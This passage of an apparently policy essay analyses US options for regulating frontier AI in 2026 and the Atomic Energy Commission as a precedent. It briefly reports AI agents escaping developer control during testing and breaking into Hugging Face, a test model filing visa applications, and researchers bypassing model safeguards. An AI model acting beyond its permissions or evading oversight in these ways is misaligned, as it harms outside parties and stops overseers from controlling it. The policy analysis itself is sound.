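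California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If he can prove this, OpenAI will struggle to use the telephone maker's defence, since it chose the task, the safeguards and the environment itself. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

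Boone reports that Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI says its own monitoring alerted it to the attack on July 19 and that it then notified Hugging Face, whereas Bonta says OpenAI has claimed that it found out from Hugging Face.

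Bonta also answers the downstream argument in the complaint, saying that businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. This point is strong when the developer is running the experiment but weaker when a criminal misuses a model, because the developer is then only one of several parties who could have prevented the harm.

Defenders of existing law can point out that Bonta needed no AI regulator to bring his case, because he relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. But he says that when he sued, four months after the break-in, OpenAI was still refusing to give him details of all the incidents it knew about. By his account, it answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. METR, which came by invitation, received more than a thousand full records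 of what agents did and thought. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need, including complete records, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models themselves. A regulator could have a legal right to all of these, and would not have to worry about being invited back.

### Which risks each approach can handle

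Wang and colleagues allow an exception for severe risks that rules on uses cannot practically reach, and harm during training or testing is the risk that best fits it. There is no use to regulate, the July break-in makes worse incidents plausible, and customers lose nothing under a rule about containing experiments. Oversight of developers can therefore handle a risk that sector regulators cannot.

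A model's ability to carry out cyberattacks fits the exception only partly, because improving security in hospitals and banks is a practical alternative to controlling the model. Sector regulators can protect some targets, while a body that tests models can warn all of them and perhaps delay a release. Neither can do much about an attacker who later downloads an open model with the same ability.

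Regulators who see a model in use are more likely to notice a flaw shared across sectors, but someone with authority over the developer may have to get it fixed. Sector regulators should handle harm that depends on the setting, because a regulator that saw only the model would mostly be guessing. The exception is a developer that sells its own chatbot to the public, because some agency then has to oversee it as a seller. Consumer protection officials may be better prepared to do that than experts on frontier models.

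## What existing statutes allow agencies to do about a model

The dispute over whether existing law is enough depends on what particular statutes let particular agencies do about a model.

### Gaps and overlaps

"Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law" (2006), by the legal scholar Jacob Gersen, describes how Congress can divide a field among agencies. Congress can give a matter to one agency or to several, and it can cover the whole field or leave part of it unassigned. Agencies with power over the same matter have overlapping jurisdiction. Gersen calls a jurisdictional gap, where no agency has power, underlap.

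A bank that uses a general-purpose model to decide loans faces overlapping oversight, because the OCC and the CFPB both supervise it. An overlap can also exist alongside a gap, as when several agencies may be able to question a developer about a dangerous model but none can clearly stop its release. It therefore helps to consider separately whether an agency can require tests, demand information or block a model.

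The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024) is the most thorough survey of these powers. It covers every law that might conceivably help the government track and license frontier models, including some that officials would probably never use. It concludes that existing law cannot support a full licensing system, though several statutes could support parts of one.

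| Law | Whom it binds | Require tests? | Demand information? | Stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Most businesses | Only through a settlement or order in a particular case | Yes, even without suspecting a violation | Only by showing that the release is unfair or deceptive |
| FDA device law | Makers of products intended for medical use | Yes, for riskier devices | Yes | Yes, but only as a medical product |
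| Export controls | Anyone who sends controlled items abroad or shares them with foreigners | Perhaps, as a condition of a licence | Yes, about exports | Yes, for foreign users |
| Defense Production Act | American industry, for national defence | Not clearly | Yes | Only on an untested reading |
| Emergency economic powers | Parties to transactions with a foreign interest | Perhaps, as a condition of a sale | Yes, about those transactions | Perhaps, for foreign customers |
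| Biological weapons law | Anyone who makes such weapons or knowingly helps certain others to | No | Through an ordinary investigation | Only by court order, on an untested theory |

### A model that helps with biological weapons

No federal statute clearly requires a developer to tell anyone when its own tests show that a newly trained model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. This is so even if the developer plans to sell access to the model worldwide next month and isn't sure its safeguards will hold.

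The FTC could demand the test results, because it can study an industry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. To stop the release, it would have to show that selling the model was an unfair practice, meaning one likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. In theory, the model could meet this test, since nobody can reasonably avoid an engineered epidemic and the FTC can act on likely harm before it happens. The FTC has also required outside audits in settlements over careless data security, and in some privacy cases it has made companies delete models they built with illegally collected data. But these are ordinary consumer protection cases, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that commentators have called the power over unfair practices an "awkward tool" for risks such as weapons development.

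The FTC would have an easier case if the developer had publicly promised never to release such a model, because the FTC could call the broken promise deceptive. A developer with an ambitious safety policy is therefore more exposed to FTC action than one that promised nothing.

The FDA has some of the strongest powers of any agency in the table, but it could do nothing here. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosing or treating disease. If the developer advertised the model for diagnosing infections, the FDA could require evidence that it diagnosed them well and could keep that product off the market. It would still have no authority over the same model sold for general use.

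The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, could act fastest. Its rules already require a licence for any export the exporter knows will help produce biological weapons. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. In August 2022 it used one to restrict Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, but American customers could still use the model, and some of them might want to make a weapon.

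Export controls are weakest against the release that is hardest to undo, which is publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The controls generally don't apply to software that anyone may obtain and share freely, so a developer might escape them by publishing the weights. The Institute for Law & AI considers a very similar case, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security forbids a developer to publish a model that would help terrorists make biological weapons, and it sees the First Amendment as the main legal obstacle. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software because the rules restrained speech in advance. Weights may deserve less protection than source code because people can't read them, but the law on this is unsettled.

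### Defence, emergency and weapons laws

The Defense Production Act lets the president collect information from companies for national defence. The Biden administration used it from January 2024 to make developers report their safety tests, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind this requirement a year later. A similar requirement today would bring the weapons result to the government's attention.

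The act also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. In theory, officials could use this power to withhold chips from developers that failed to meet safety requirements. No president has used the power since the Cold War, and using it this way would be unprecedented. Most of the act also lapses unless Congress regularly renews it, and the renewal in force when the Institute wrote ran only to September 2025.

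A permanent section of the act may be more useful. It lets the president approve agreements between competitors and gives the companies a defence against antitrust suits. The leading developers could use it to agree not to release a model with this ability, although no company would have to join.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president power over transactions with foreign countries or nationals, but only after he declares an emergency over a threat that arises largely outside the United States. He might use it to require safety tests before a developer sold subscriptions abroad. But the act exempts "informational materials", and it's unclear whether model weights qualify. The act would also be poorly suited to dealing with an American terrorist using an American model.

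The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 seems the closest fit, but it may be hard to apply to a model. It forbids anyone to develop a biological weapon or knowingly help a foreign state or an organisation to do so, and the government can ask a court to prevent the offence. A developer that had read its own test results could hardly deny knowing about the danger, but knowing that a model might help someone is different from knowingly helping a particular group. The ban on helping others also doesn't mention lone attackers. The Institute for Law & AI found no case in which the government had used the act to block a technology that also had legitimate uses.

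The Atomic Energy Act restricts all data on the design of nuclear weapons, and the attorney general can ask a court to stop a disclosure. A capable enough model might work out such data from public sources, which would give the government at least an argument for acting against the model. Biology has no comparable category of restricted knowledge.

Agencies' powers to obtain information overlap, and in this example the government could probably get the test results if it thought to ask for them. It could try to block foreign access within days. No existing statute clearly lets it stop sales to Americans, so it would have to persuade a judge to accept a new use of an old law or persuade the developer to hold back.

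### How courts treat old statutes and new problems

Judges have become less willing to accept such new uses. In *Loper Bright*, herring fishermen challenged a rule that made them pay for federal observers on their boats. The statute allowed the government to require observers but didn't clearly make these fishermen pay for them. The Supreme Court used the case to end deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes, so judges would decide for themselves whether "unfair" in the FTC Act covered weapons risks.

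The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle to rules for a whole industry. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned many evictions under a 1944 law that let it make rules to stop diseases from spreading between states. The law's examples included fumigation and pest extermination. In 2021 the Supreme Court blocked the ban, saying that Congress would have spoken clearly if it had wanted to give the agency so much power.

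Courts could easily reject a biological weapons rule for AI too. A 2002 law requires the Department of Health and Human Services to prevent terrorists from getting listed pathogens and toxins. The department could argue that licensing AI models would serve this purpose, but the Institute for Law & AI expects that courts would reject a licensing system based only on that law. The department would have a better case for requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders for dangerous sequences, because that is much closer to controlling pathogens.

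The doctrine is less of a threat when an agency acts against one company, because a single case has smaller economic effects than a rule for every developer. This encourages agencies to proceed case by case. *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) suggests that courts may also widen the gaps between agencies' powers by reading statutes narrowly.

Emergency powers have limits too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs, although it lets the president "regulate" imports. Opponents could cite that ruling against a president who claimed that the same word allowed him to license AI models.

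Export controls are much better protected from legal challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Commerce's actions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the requirements for public comment and the right to judicial review. A company can still argue that Commerce acted wholly outside its powers or violated the Constitution, but these claims are harder to win. The government therefore had a legal reason to choose export controls when it wanted to restrict a model quickly, even though Congress designed them for a different purpose.

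### The June order and the shutdown of two models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to share new frontier models with the government voluntarily for up to 30 days before wider release. The order also asked them to help choose "trusted partners" for early access (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to design the arrangement. They also had to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and decide what score would make a model a "covered frontier model".

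A test of cyber abilities could miss the model in the example. If it was excellent at biology but only ordinary at hacking, it might fall below the threshold.

On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to the company's Mythos and Fable models. Officials had heard that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The company couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, and the export restriction in practice stopped domestic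 use too.

The letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm identifies several weaknesses in this reasoning:

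- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- BIS had published three opinions, between 2009 and 2014, saying that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export.
- Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if BIS already had it.
- The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner in the world.

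Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern. But a reasonable fear about China doesn't by itself justify requiring a licence for a Canadian lawyer.

On June 26 Commerce allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

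The episode suggests that the government can act against a dangerous model, but that the available power is poorly suited to the job. Export controls let Commerce cut off access, but gave it no standing procedure for testing the model first or for deciding when a fix was good enough. Just Security warns that without broader safety rules, private orders to individual companies may be Commerce's only option.

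### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration then turned to voluntary promises. In late September, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to oversee the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is one of its vice chairs. The Force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

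The charter that the Super Intelligence Force adopted on October 15 gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned that delay by companies in reporting such incidents "will not be tolerated". They also asked the president's science advisers for a report that will cover biosecurity, but discussed no new laws or rules.

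On December 3, the six companies agreed with the Force on the accord's first deadlines. By December 31, each must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, each must have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. However, Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments remain voluntary and that no deadline applies to the auditors' work.

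In the biological weapons example, an auditor might therefore discover the test result after the model was on sale. The published commitments don't mention a power for auditors to delay a release. A promise to hire an auditor is also fairly easy to keep, since a company can meet the deadline before the auditor has examined anything.

The promises may still have some legal force because the companies made them publicly. The FTC has often treated a broken privacy promise as deception, and it could try the same argument against a company that claimed to have an independent auditor but didn't. The FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to consumers. A company that openly left the accord would be much harder to pursue.

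### Whether the government now licenses models

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the June arrangements are voluntary in name only. It says that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it.

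On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners that it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman said publicly that he had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On July 8, news reports said the administration had approved a broad release. OpenAI may have been legally free to refuse the request, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products.

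The administration can point to its own order, which says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress says the Commerce letter starkly contradicts that sentence. The contradiction is less clear legally, because the sentence limits what officials can do under that section, and Commerce claimed its power from a separate statute. But a developer deciding whether to refuse a request will care more about what Commerce might do next than about which statute it would cite.

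The evidence of de facto licensing comes mainly from two companies over about a month, and the accord's published commitments cover companies' internal controls, not permission to release models. The term describes what happened to GPT-5.6 well, but it may overstate how the government treats models in general. Outsiders can't easily check, because the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. In a September 9 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Trump to publish it.

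The secrecy matters because, without the published standards and right of appeal found in a normal licensing law, a president could favour a friendly company and nobody could prove it. The Center for American Progress gives the example of one political party getting a powerful model before an election while the other does not. It accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with disclosure and judicial review, as some current bills would.

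No court is known to have ruled on the export order. Legion, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control and emergency statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

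Anthropic won a related case about government purchasing. In February and March the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin struck down the Pentagon's designation and held that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence as "slim."

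The ruling shows that judges will examine national security claims against an AI developer, but it does not settle whether BIS can treat access to a model as an export. A developer that received another letter like the June 12 letter would have to decide, before any court had answered that question, whether to shut down its model.

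## The Atomic Energy Commission: one agency to promote and to regulate

Congress has created new agencies for new technologies before. It set up the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1934 for radio, telephones and telegraphs, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 for nuclear energy, and what is now the FAA in 1958 for aviation. The same four questions help to compare them:

- Who oversaw the technology before the new agency?
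- Why did that arrangement fail, or why did people think it had failed?
- What powers did Congress give the new agency?
- What went wrong later?

### How good a guide these agencies are

Fame is a poor reason to treat an agency as a precedent. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, takes a more systematic approach. It scores federal agencies on five features that seemed relevant to a regulator of advanced AI and identifies the regulators in the top 5 percent overall. The table gives percentile scores for five of these regulators. A score of 98 means that an agency scored higher than about 98 percent of the others.

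| Feature | How the study measured it | EPA | Federal Reserve | NRC | FCC | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Binding words such as "shall" and "must" in its regulations | 100 | 93 | 97 | 99 | 98 |
| Expertise | Share of staff with a doctorate | 96 | 99 | 88 | 89 | No data |
| Enforcement | Fines since 2000 on companies now in the S&P 500 | 98 | 86 | 48 | 82 | 78 |
| Risk assessment | Terms about assessing risk in its regulations | 99 | 100 | 98 | 75 | 94 |
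| Uncertainty | Terms about assessing uncertainty in its regulations | 100 | 97 | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Overall | All five combined | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 96 |

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) came first, and on a scale that preserves the gaps between agencies, it scored nearly twice as high as the second-place Federal Reserve. Several other financial regulators, including the OCC, ranked above the FCC and the FAA. The AEC is missing because it closed in 1975, but its successor as a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), did well.

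These scores are rough. The Food and Drug Administration scored zero for uncertainty, although it judges drugs on the statistics of clinical trials. Anderson-Samways and colleagues also tried to measure attention to unlikely catastrophes, which matters a lot for frontier models, but dropped the measure because they couldn't get valid results. They present the ranking as a list of agencies worth studying and don't endorse any of them as a model.

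The ranking suggests looking to the EPA and the bank regulators before the FCC for a model for everyday AI rules. Anderson-Samways and colleagues found no FCC regulation that seemed relevant to AI, though they thought the agency's overall structure might be. But the scores describe agencies as they are now, so they can't be used to judge whether Congress was right to create them, merge them or break them up. The histories of the AEC, the FCC and the FAA are more useful for that. They can show how an arrangement goes wrong, but three hand-picked cases can't establish how often that happens.

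### From the Army to a civilian commission

Before the AEC, the Army ran the American nuclear programme through the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. People disagreed about whether the Army should keep control in peacetime, though few thought it had failed in running the project.

The War Department wrote the first version of the May-Johnson bill, which would have put all further work on atomic energy under the control of the government, and perhaps of the armed forces. According to the Nuclear Museum, the vast majority of the Manhattan Project's scientists opposed it. Many wanted to exchange scientific findings freely again now that the war was over, according to a history from Y-12, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. President Truman withdrew his support. In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute that would put civilians in charge. General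 Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought it too weak on security, but a compromise version became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

The act gave the AEC five commissioners, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. It also gave the AEC ownership of all fissionable material (the fuel for bombs and reactors) and of the plants that made bomb components. Private companies could not use atomic energy commercially. Power Magazine quotes Clare Boothe Luce, a Republican congresswoman, on the commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers", which she disliked but thought national security might require. To supervise the commission, Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both houses and exclusive control over nuclear legislation.

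The AEC took over from the Manhattan Project in January 1947. By 1952 it employed about 6,700 people directly and its contractors employed about 135,000, according to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), an official history of nuclear regulation. At this stage the AEC was mainly an owner and a weapons maker, with no private nuclear power industry to regulate.

### The dual mandate of 1954

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, although the country was not short of electricity. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the government's hurry mostly to the Cold War: officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian nuclear power, and they wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses.

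The new act let companies build and run reactors under licence. It required the AEC to encourage the industry and also to protect the public from radiation, while the agency continued to make weapons. Congress later gave the FAA a similar dual mandate.

Many utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants, which cost more than coal plants and could ruin their owners in a bad accident. The AEC offered subsidies, research in its laboratories and seven years' free use of government-owned fuel. Companies still worried about accidents, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million that private insurers would provide for each reactor.

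An agency that is persuading companies to enter an industry has a reason to avoid alarming them. In 1955 Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, warned that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Libby and his colleagues cared about safety, partly because an accident could destroy the industry they were trying to build. But nobody had much experience of running power reactors, so the staff had to judge which precautions were necessary, and the wish to see reactors built could influence that judgement.

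### How promotion affected safety work

The effect appeared almost immediately in licensing. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type designed to make more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told a House committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

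The AEC's own staff were more optimistic because the company had agreed to do further tests. In August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, acknowledged that the commissioners would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but he said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The company still had to answer the safety questions before it could get an operating licence.

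Walker and Wellock attribute decisions like this to a difference between the two duties. Everyone could see whether companies were building reactors, but safety was a matter of judgement. AEC officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that someone would build the reactors. Nuclear power needed immediate help, while safety questions could apparently wait until the science improved.

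Some of the Detroit reactor's fuel melted in an accident in October 1966. The accident released no dangerous amount of radiation outside the plant, so both the advisers and the commissioners could claim to have been partly right.

The case led the Joint Committee to consider splitting the AEC as early as 1957. The committee's staff advised against this, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead required public hearings on reactor applications and made the AEC publish its safety advisers' reports. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because they were attached to the insurance bill it wanted.

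The regulators were also short of money and staff. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, and many of these were several times larger than any in operation. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent and its workload by about 600 percent. The average review of a construction application lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months, and utilities complained bitterly.

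Larger reactors also weakened an important safety assumption. Engineers had relied on the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, to hold in radiation even if the fuel melted. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that in a large reactor the molten fuel might break through the containment. Public safety therefore depended much more on the emergency cooling system, which was supposed to flood the reactor with water if a pipe broke, but very few experiments had tested whether it would.

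The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho to find out. But it moved money from that project, and from other safety research on ordinary reactors, to developing fast breeders, which its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called "a priority national goal". This is probably the clearest evidence that the dual mandate weakened safety work. The White House budget office largely decided the AEC's total budget, but Walker points out that the AEC had much more control over how to divide it.

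In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests with an electrically heated model of a reactor core. When they let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water, steam pressure kept about 90 percent of the emergency water from reaching the core, and it flowed out through the same break. The model was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches for the core of a power reactor, and differed from a real core in other ways. The tests therefore did not prove that emergency cooling would fail in a real reactor, but they cast doubt on the calculations engineers used to predict what would happen in an accident.

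The results came at a bad time for the AEC. Utilities and the Joint Committee wanted faster licensing, and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the breeder. The AEC tried to keep the tests out of public view and withheld information about them even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971 it published interim standards for emergency cooling, before the task force it had set up to study the problem had finished. Some plants would still have to run at lower power to meet the standards.

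News of the tests got out anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics founded in 1969, attacked the interim standards as vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts. The AEC held public hearings from January 1972 to July 1973, hoping to settle the matter for all reactors at once. The hearings took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. They revealed that the AEC's experts disagreed, and led to final standards with what Walker and Wellock call "small but important revisions".

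The dual mandate also affected which dangers the AEC wanted to regulate. Nuclear plants released warm water that could harm fish, but the AEC said it had no legal power over this because its statute covered only radiation, and the courts agreed. When members of Congress proposed to close this gap, the AEC opposed the bills unless coal plants had to meet the same conditions, because it feared that nuclear power would otherwise be at a disadvantage. Treating both kinds of plant alike was reasonable, but an agency responsible only for safety would have had less reason to insist on it.

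Historians employed by the NRC wrote both official histories, and the NRC might seem to benefit from an unflattering account of its predecessor. Walker says the NRC put no restrictions on him, and he is often fair to the AEC. He credits its regulatory staff with imposing rules that the industry opposed. He also thinks the AEC suffered from tight budgets and from a distrust of government and science that it could do little about. But he thinks its priorities fed that distrust and damaged both its promotion of nuclear power and its reputation for safety.

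### The split of 1974

The AEC first tried to reform itself. In October 1971 its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told an industry audience not to expect the agency to fight the industry's "political, social, and commercial battles". He said the AEC would act mainly as a referee. But the law still required it to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and critics compared it to a fox guarding a henhouse.

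Supporters of nuclear power also wanted a change. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors, presumably to license them faster. A separate regulator therefore had support from people who wanted quicker licensing as well as from people who wanted stricter regulation.

*Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the Senate's bill, describes the AEC's regulatory division as "weak and undernourished" compared with its development side. In 1969 the division received $9 million, or 3.8 percent of what the AEC spent on developing and regulating civilian reactors. By 1974 it received $54 million, or 14 percent. Its budget grew sixfold while the number of plants, including planned ones, little more than doubled. These figures understate the AEC's spending on safety, because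 the office that managed reactor-safety research was on the development side.

That location was part of the problem, because the people who chose the safety experiments worked for the side of the agency that developed reactors. The administration's original bill would largely have kept this arrangement, since the new regulator would have depended on outside contractors and the new development agency for research. The committee insisted on giving the regulator its own research office. The White House budget office expected safety research to take $53 million of the regulator's first-year operating budget of about $125 million.

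The committee also thought it was a problem that the AEC's commissioners had so much development work that they left day-to-day regulation to a director. The new commissioners would work only on regulation.

President Ford signed the act on October 11, 1974. The NRC took over the licensing and regulation of civilian reactors, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over research and weapons. Both agencies opened on January 19, 1975. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) traces the later history of ERDA, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

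### Safer oversight or a stalled industry

The NRC (2014) wrote that the United States "led the way in ensuring credible oversight" by separating the regulator from the promoter. This is weak evidence, because the agency is praising its own independence. Walker and Wellock claim more modestly that the NRC's safety judgements were less likely to come second to development than those of the AEC's regulatory staff.

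The NRC still missed some dangers despite its independence. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut its flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The NRC, like the AEC before it, had concentrated on breaks in large pipes and paid much less attention to small failures. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and warned the operators.

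The containment building held, little radiation escaped, and in two decades of studies researchers found no increase in cancer that they could attribute to the accident. The NRC then required better operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at each site, and created an office to study reports from working plants. It made these changes without having to defend a development programme, though an agency with a dual mandate might have made them too.

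Critics of the NRC say it stopped the industry from growing. The Senate committee had relayed a forecast of 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the country ended up with about 100. Utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after 1978. After Three Mile Island, the NRC suspended new operating licences for months, and its new requirements forced owners to make expensive changes to plants they were already building.

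The timing makes it hard to blame the split for all of this. Reviews were already taking longer under the AEC. Orders fell sharply in the mid-1970s, when growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. The NRC granted more than 40 full-power licences in the nine years after August 1980, mostly to plants with construction permits from the mid-1970s. In 2012 it authorised two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They entered service in 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget, largely because of design and construction problems.

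The critics have a good argument about incentives. Congress will blame the NRC if a reactor melts down, but nobody will hold it responsible if a utility gives up on a reactor and burns coal instead, even though people may die from the air pollution. A regulator with no duty to promote an industry can therefore be too cautious, just as one with such a duty can be too lenient.

Congress and the White House have acted on this argument. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its licensing would not unnecessarily limit the civilian use of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months. Both measures require the NRC to give more weight to the drawbacks of delay, though neither made it a promoter as the AEC was.

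### What the AI debate takes from the AEC

People who disagree about AI regulation cite different parts of this history. *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), published in The National Interest by two fellows of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, praises the 1954 act. It argues that a country facing a powerful rival needs a single, clear federal framework that encourages companies to develop the technology, and cites the AEC as an example of a single regulator. Sunstein instead cites the NRC as a precedent for his AI commission. By contrast, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), opposes slowing AI and calls the obstruction of nuclear power perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

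The 1954 act is an awkward model for AI because it combined promotion and safety, which Congress separated 20 years later. This objection does not rule out one clear federal regulator, since the NRC is also the only federal agency that licenses civilian reactors. Andreessen's comparison depends on how much of the decline in nuclear power was due to regulation, and the fall in orders before Three Mile Island suggests that regulation was only one cause.

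The SAFE AI Act draft and the July FRONTIER Act could recreate the AEC's problem in a milder form, because both let the Secretary of Commerce, who also promotes exports, decide whether to block a model. A separate office for the safety staff would not solve this. The AEC's regulators had their own staff and director but still answered to commissioners who wanted reactors built. The Joint Committee's 1957 worry applies to AI, where skilled people are also scarce and a purely regulatory agency might struggle to hire them.

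The biggest difference between atomic energy and AI is who owned the technology at the start. The government invented the atomic bomb and owned the fuel, the main laboratories and much of the secret knowledge. When it let companies into the industry, it could attach conditions to what they needed from it. Private companies built and own today's frontier models, so an AI regulator would have to impose conditions on an industry that already exists.

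AI needs less promotion than nuclear power did. The AEC had to subsidise companies and help insure them before they would build reactors, whereas AI developers are already spending enormous sums. An American AI regulator would not need a duty to encourage them, though a president worried about China might still press it to regulate them lightly.

An AI regulator would have a harder time getting information than the AEC did. The AEC paid for the emergency cooling tests and had the results before the public did. An AI regulator could test the models it was given, but it might never learn that a developer's internal tests of an unreleased model had gone badly unless the law required the developer to report the results.

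## The Federal Communications Commission: merging divided powers over radio and wires

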